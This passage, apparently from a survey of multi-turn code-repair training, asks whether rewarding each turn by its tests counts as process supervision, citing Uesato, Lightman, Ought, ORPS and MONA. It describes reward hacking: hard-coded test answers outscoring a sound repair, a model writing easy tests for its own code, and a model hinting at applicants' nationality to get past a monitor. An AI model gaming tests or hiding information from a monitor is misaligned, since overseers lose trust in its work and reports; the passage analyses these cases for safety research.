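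Sorting failures by cause can also leave real mistakes unpenalized. Li and colleagues ignore attempts in which the model fills its context or exceeds the output limit, so training doesn't directly discourage rambling. *MONA* instead scores any sandbox failure as −1 to discourage very buggy code. This could penalize the model for a machine fault, but such failures almost never occurred in the final experiments.

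The effect of handling faults separately is unknown. Li and colleagues kept their whole system for managing attempts fixed in every comparison because, they say, disabling any one part of it in preliminary runs often made training collapse or become unstable. The full method reached 53.5%, but that result also reflects the judge's reward and separate scores for individual steps.

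## Is rewarding each turn by its tests process supervision?

Scoring every turn by its tests resembles process supervision in that the model gets a reward for its intermediate attempts as well as its final program, but the term has more than one definition. Researchers have credited process supervision with helping the model learn more from each example and with making it safer, by giving people better reason to trust what it does. The safety benefit depends on more than how often the model is rewarded.

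### Definitions from mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a model on grade-school math problems. Outcome-based supervision checks only the final answer, while process-based supervision covers each step of the reasoning, including the last one, which states the answer.

A model trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% of problems wrong, similar to the 23.5% for a model trained only on final answers. But human raters found faulty reasoning behind 11.4% of the imitation model's correct answers and 19.8% of the answer-trained model's. In one solution, the answer-trained model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still reached the correct number of face masks.

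*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) applied the distinction to reward models, which learn to score another model's output. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from whether the final answer was right, and a process-supervised one learns from feedback on each step. Human labelers supplied about 800,000 step labels, usually stopping at the first mistake in a solution. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model. The two models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison in which only the supervision differed.

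Neither experiment involved programming, but Uesato and colleagues note that the distinction applies to any sequence of actions, which a supervisor can judge one at a time or by the eventual outcome. A turn of code repair could be one of those actions.

### The safety case

The research organization Ought (2022) argued for process supervision on safety grounds in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It defines process-based systems as ones built from steps that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning, and outcome-based systems as ones optimized as a whole for their final results.

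Ought's argument is partly about tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts that span decades, and partly about measures that only approximate what people want. A capable enough system will find ways to raise such a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. Ought proposes instead asking whether each piece of work is the right thing to do, given how it is meant to function. It gives the example of programmers, who trust an algorithm because they have reasoned about what each line does. Running tests is the empirical alternative to such reasoning.

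Uesato and colleagues also argue that an assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction could gain by tampering with the user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action separately, and each action earns only its own rating, training doesn't reward the assistant for influencing later ratings.

### Three criteria in one term

The definitions and the safety case involve three criteria: whether each intermediate step gets its own signal, whether that signal is based on the method or only on its output, and whether the signal depends on later success.

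A reward can meet one criterion without meeting the others. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome-supervised reward model that scores every step, but the training label for each step is whether the whole solution reached the right answer. They also point out that a person rating intermediate steps might assess the steps themselves or only their results.

Research on code has the same ambiguity. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model completed partial programs and automated tests checked the completions. This work is called process supervision, and each partial program did get its own label, but the label depended on whether the code written afterwards passed the tests.

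### The case for yes

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as giving a reward at each step, and outcome supervision as giving only the total reward for the whole sequence. *VeriGate* (2026) also distinguishes the two by how finely they divide the feedback, although its process rewards come from a learned model that scores reasoning steps. If the criterion is how often rewards are given, rewarding each turn by its tests is process supervision.

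Treating a turn as a step is reasonable, because the model gets new information after each program and can use it to choose what to do next. *MONA* uses much the same boundary, ending a step when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on.

The judge in process supervision can also be an automatic check rather than a person or a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using learned models to judge steps makes rewards opaque and open to gaming again, problems that automatic checks had removed for final answers. It proposes checking each step automatically against a declared type, which specifies what kind of data the step may take and return. A test suite is also an automatic check, but unlike some type checks, a few tests can't cover every input.

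Yu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, go further and treat reasoning about how to improve an outcome as the process to supervise. Their method, outcome-refining process supervision (ORPS), was also part of the paper's original title. It searches for a program without training the model. At each step the model reasons about what to change and writes several candidate programs, which the system runs. The same model then reads the reasoning, the code and the results, writes a critique and gives a process score $\rho$. The system keeps the candidates with the highest values of

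$$q = \alpha\rho + \beta\omega, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

where $\omega$ is an outcome score based on the tests, running time and measures of the code's complexity.

On 162 difficult programming problems, ORPS solved 59.9% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It solved 43.8% without execution results and 55.6% without explicit reasoning before each program. When the model scored individual lines of reasoning instead of complete programs that had been run, ORPS solved only 38.3%. Yu and colleagues explain that a judge of unfinished reasoning has little information. This result supports using a whole program as the unit of supervision, at least when the judge is a model of this size that hasn't been trained to judge.

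However, the formula doesn't support calling test scores alone process supervision. Yu and colleagues say that setting $\alpha$ to 0, which removes the model's critique from the score, gives outcome supervision. Turn-level rewards based only on tests correspond to that setting. Even the outcome score in ORPS includes properties of the code itself, which a typical turn-level reward does not.

### The case for no

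Each attempt is a complete program that could serve as the final answer, and the tests check it the same way they would at the end of the episode. COBALT's main reward uses the same formula on the first turn as on the third. Rewarding three such turns therefore means judging three outcomes in a row, without assessing the reasoning that produced them.

In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, a step was part of a solution. A line of algebra usually has no final answer to check, so someone had to read it and decide whether it followed. Test-based rewards never require that judgment, so if a model writes a false diagnosis of its bug but happens to produce a correct program, training reinforces the diagnosis along with the program.

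On its spectrum from process to outcome, Ought places systems whose parts have clear roles but are individually trained on outcomes somewhere in between. Repair over several turns barely fits that description, because every turn has the same role of writing the whole program.

### Denser credit without oversight

A better answer separates two effects that process supervision combined in mathematics, which Lightman and colleagues discuss separately. Step labels make credit assignment easier because they show where a solution went wrong. They also reward reasoning that people endorse, which Lightman and colleagues consider safer than using results as a stand-in for good behavior.

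Turn-level rewards provide part of the first benefit because they can show that the second program was worse than the first, which a single reward at the end can't. But they don't locate the mistake within a program or oversee the reasoning. They also don't help with Ought's long-term tasks, because they need a measurable result at every turn. If the tests can be gamed, using them more often doesn't make them harder to game.

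The table applies the three criteria to five methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Does each attempt get its own test-based signal? | What does the signal judge? | Does an early attempt's credit depend on later success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEF | No | The final program's test results | Yes |
| GRPO-MT | No | The final program's test results | Yes |
| MURPHY | Yes | Test results of the attempt and its repairs | Yes, if the attempt failed |
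| μCode | Yes | The program's text, using a verifier trained on test results | No |
| COBALT | Yes | The attempt's test results | No |

RLEF also penalizes turns without valid code, and COBALT has small terms for formatting and reasoning length, but these don't assess whether the reasoning is sound. None of the five methods has a judge trained or instructed to assess the approach behind a program. If process supervision only requires a separate signal for each attempt, MURPHY, μCode and COBALT all count. If the signal must also be independent of later success, only μCode and COBALT count.

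### A cheat and a sound repair

Suppose ten tests set the reward and a first attempt passed six of them. One second program prints stored answers to all ten, perhaps because the same tests supplied the feedback. Another fixes the fault that the error message pointed to but fails one test because of an unrelated mistake. In either case, the episode ends after the second program. The table shows what each program would earn, leaving out RLEF's KL penalty and COBALT's terms for formatting and length.

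| Method | Hard-coded answers, 10 of 10 | Sound repair, 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| RLEF | +1 | −1 |
| GRPO-MT, with pass rate as the reward | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MURPHY | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| μCode, label used to train the verifier | 1 | 0 |
| COBALT | 1.04 | 0.23 |

All five methods favor the cheat. A reviewer who read the code would reject it immediately, however many tests it passed.

The repair is a harder case because it is wrong and a user couldn't rely on it. Process supervision would mark the correction as right and the slip as a mistake. A single score for the turn can't do this, because a whole program is too large a step for that kind of feedback.

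If the repair had another turn, MURPHY could raise its credit to 1.0 if a revision were correct, and RLEF could give it a share of the credit for a final success. But both would do the same for a failed program followed by a cheat, because they measure later success only by test results.

How much this matters depends on the tests. Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. Competition problems with many hidden tests come fairly close to the first case, but software without thorough tests does not.

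### What does μCode's verifier judge?

Jain and colleagues contrast their verifier with the process reward functions usually used in multi-turn training. They claim two advantages for it: its score depends only on the problem and the current program, not on earlier states, and it can be trained by ordinary supervised learning on correctness labels.

The first advantage has a drawback, since the verifier's score can't reflect whether a program was a sensible response to the failure. The second hardly distinguishes the verifier from the process reward models in mathematics, which also learned from labels in the ordinary way. The important difference is that people labeled the steps in mathematics, while μCode's labels come from running tests on the programs, so its verifier is an outcome-supervised reward model.

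A reward model trained only on outcomes may still learn something about method. The predictions of Uesato and colleagues' outcome-supervised reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Using the model to choose among solutions cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% achieved with a process-supervised model.

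*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a similar idea by rewarding a model only for correctly predicting whether a solution succeeded. The aim is to improve the checks of individual steps that the model writes while making the prediction. The argument depends on the assumption that the validity of the steps determines the outcome.

That assumption fails for a hard-coded program that passes every test. Uesato and colleagues warn that their result may depend on mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. A verifier trained on test results might give hard-coded answers low scores because they resemble failed programs, but if such answers often pass in its training data, it will learn to score them highly. Jain and colleagues' results don't show which would happen.

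### One-step training and approval are different things

Writers on AI safety sometimes define process supervision more strictly. A January 2025 update to the blog post *Thoughts on process-based supervision* gives MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) as another name for the idea. The paper *MONA*, however, uses "process supervision" to mean step-level rewards and argues that they aren't enough to prevent reward hacking under ordinary reinforcement learning.

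MONA has two parts. Myopic optimization means that training adjusts each step using only the reward for that step. Non-myopic approval means that an overseer predicts how useful the step will be later and includes this in the reward. The model at step $i$ therefore maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval.

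In *MONA*'s coding experiment, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write easy tests for its own code, even though the tests earned their own reward. A separate language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. MONA training used the same rewards and differed only in not counting the code's reward toward the test-writing turn.

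Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had first prompted the model to write incorrect solutions so that there was room for improvement, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

Another experiment suggests that limiting training to one step can matter more than the overseer's signal. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training the model learned to hint at nationality through its wording, but under MONA it did not. The results were much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward in one experiment. The model rarely mentioned nationality openly even before training, so the monitor had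 little to penalize.

μCode and COBALT share MONA's limit to one step but have no overseer's approval. If a model could edit the test file, COBALT's limit would remove the incentive to weaken a test on one turn in order to pass it on the next. Both methods still reward cheating within a single turn. *MONA* acknowledges the same limit, since its model could still hard-code the expected outputs when it wrote the code.

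Approval could also fix a weakness of single-step rewards. In the earlier example, the first program has a 30% chance of being correct, and its failure leaves the odds unchanged. The second has a 20% chance, but its failure raises the next attempt's chance to 80%. A one-step learner prefers the first. An overseer who correctly predicted the later benefits would add 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the first program's expected reward and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the second's. The totals would then be 0.51 and 0.84, so the learner would prefer the second, more informative program. *MONA* proves more generally that one-step training finds the best policy when the predictions of future value are perfect.

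MURPHY can also credit an informative failure, but it does so by generating and testing repairs. MONA's approval must not depend on such observed consequences. When the researchers in the loan experiment based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model completed the task, the cheating returned. The trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy acted on it. A method that rewards whatever helps later attempts pass will also reward help that a reviewer would reject.

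For code repair, approval would require a person or a trusted model to read each program and its proposed fix before seeing the results. *MONA* advises making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A short competition program might be small enough to evaluate accurately as one step, but a patch that spans a large repository might have to be split into several.
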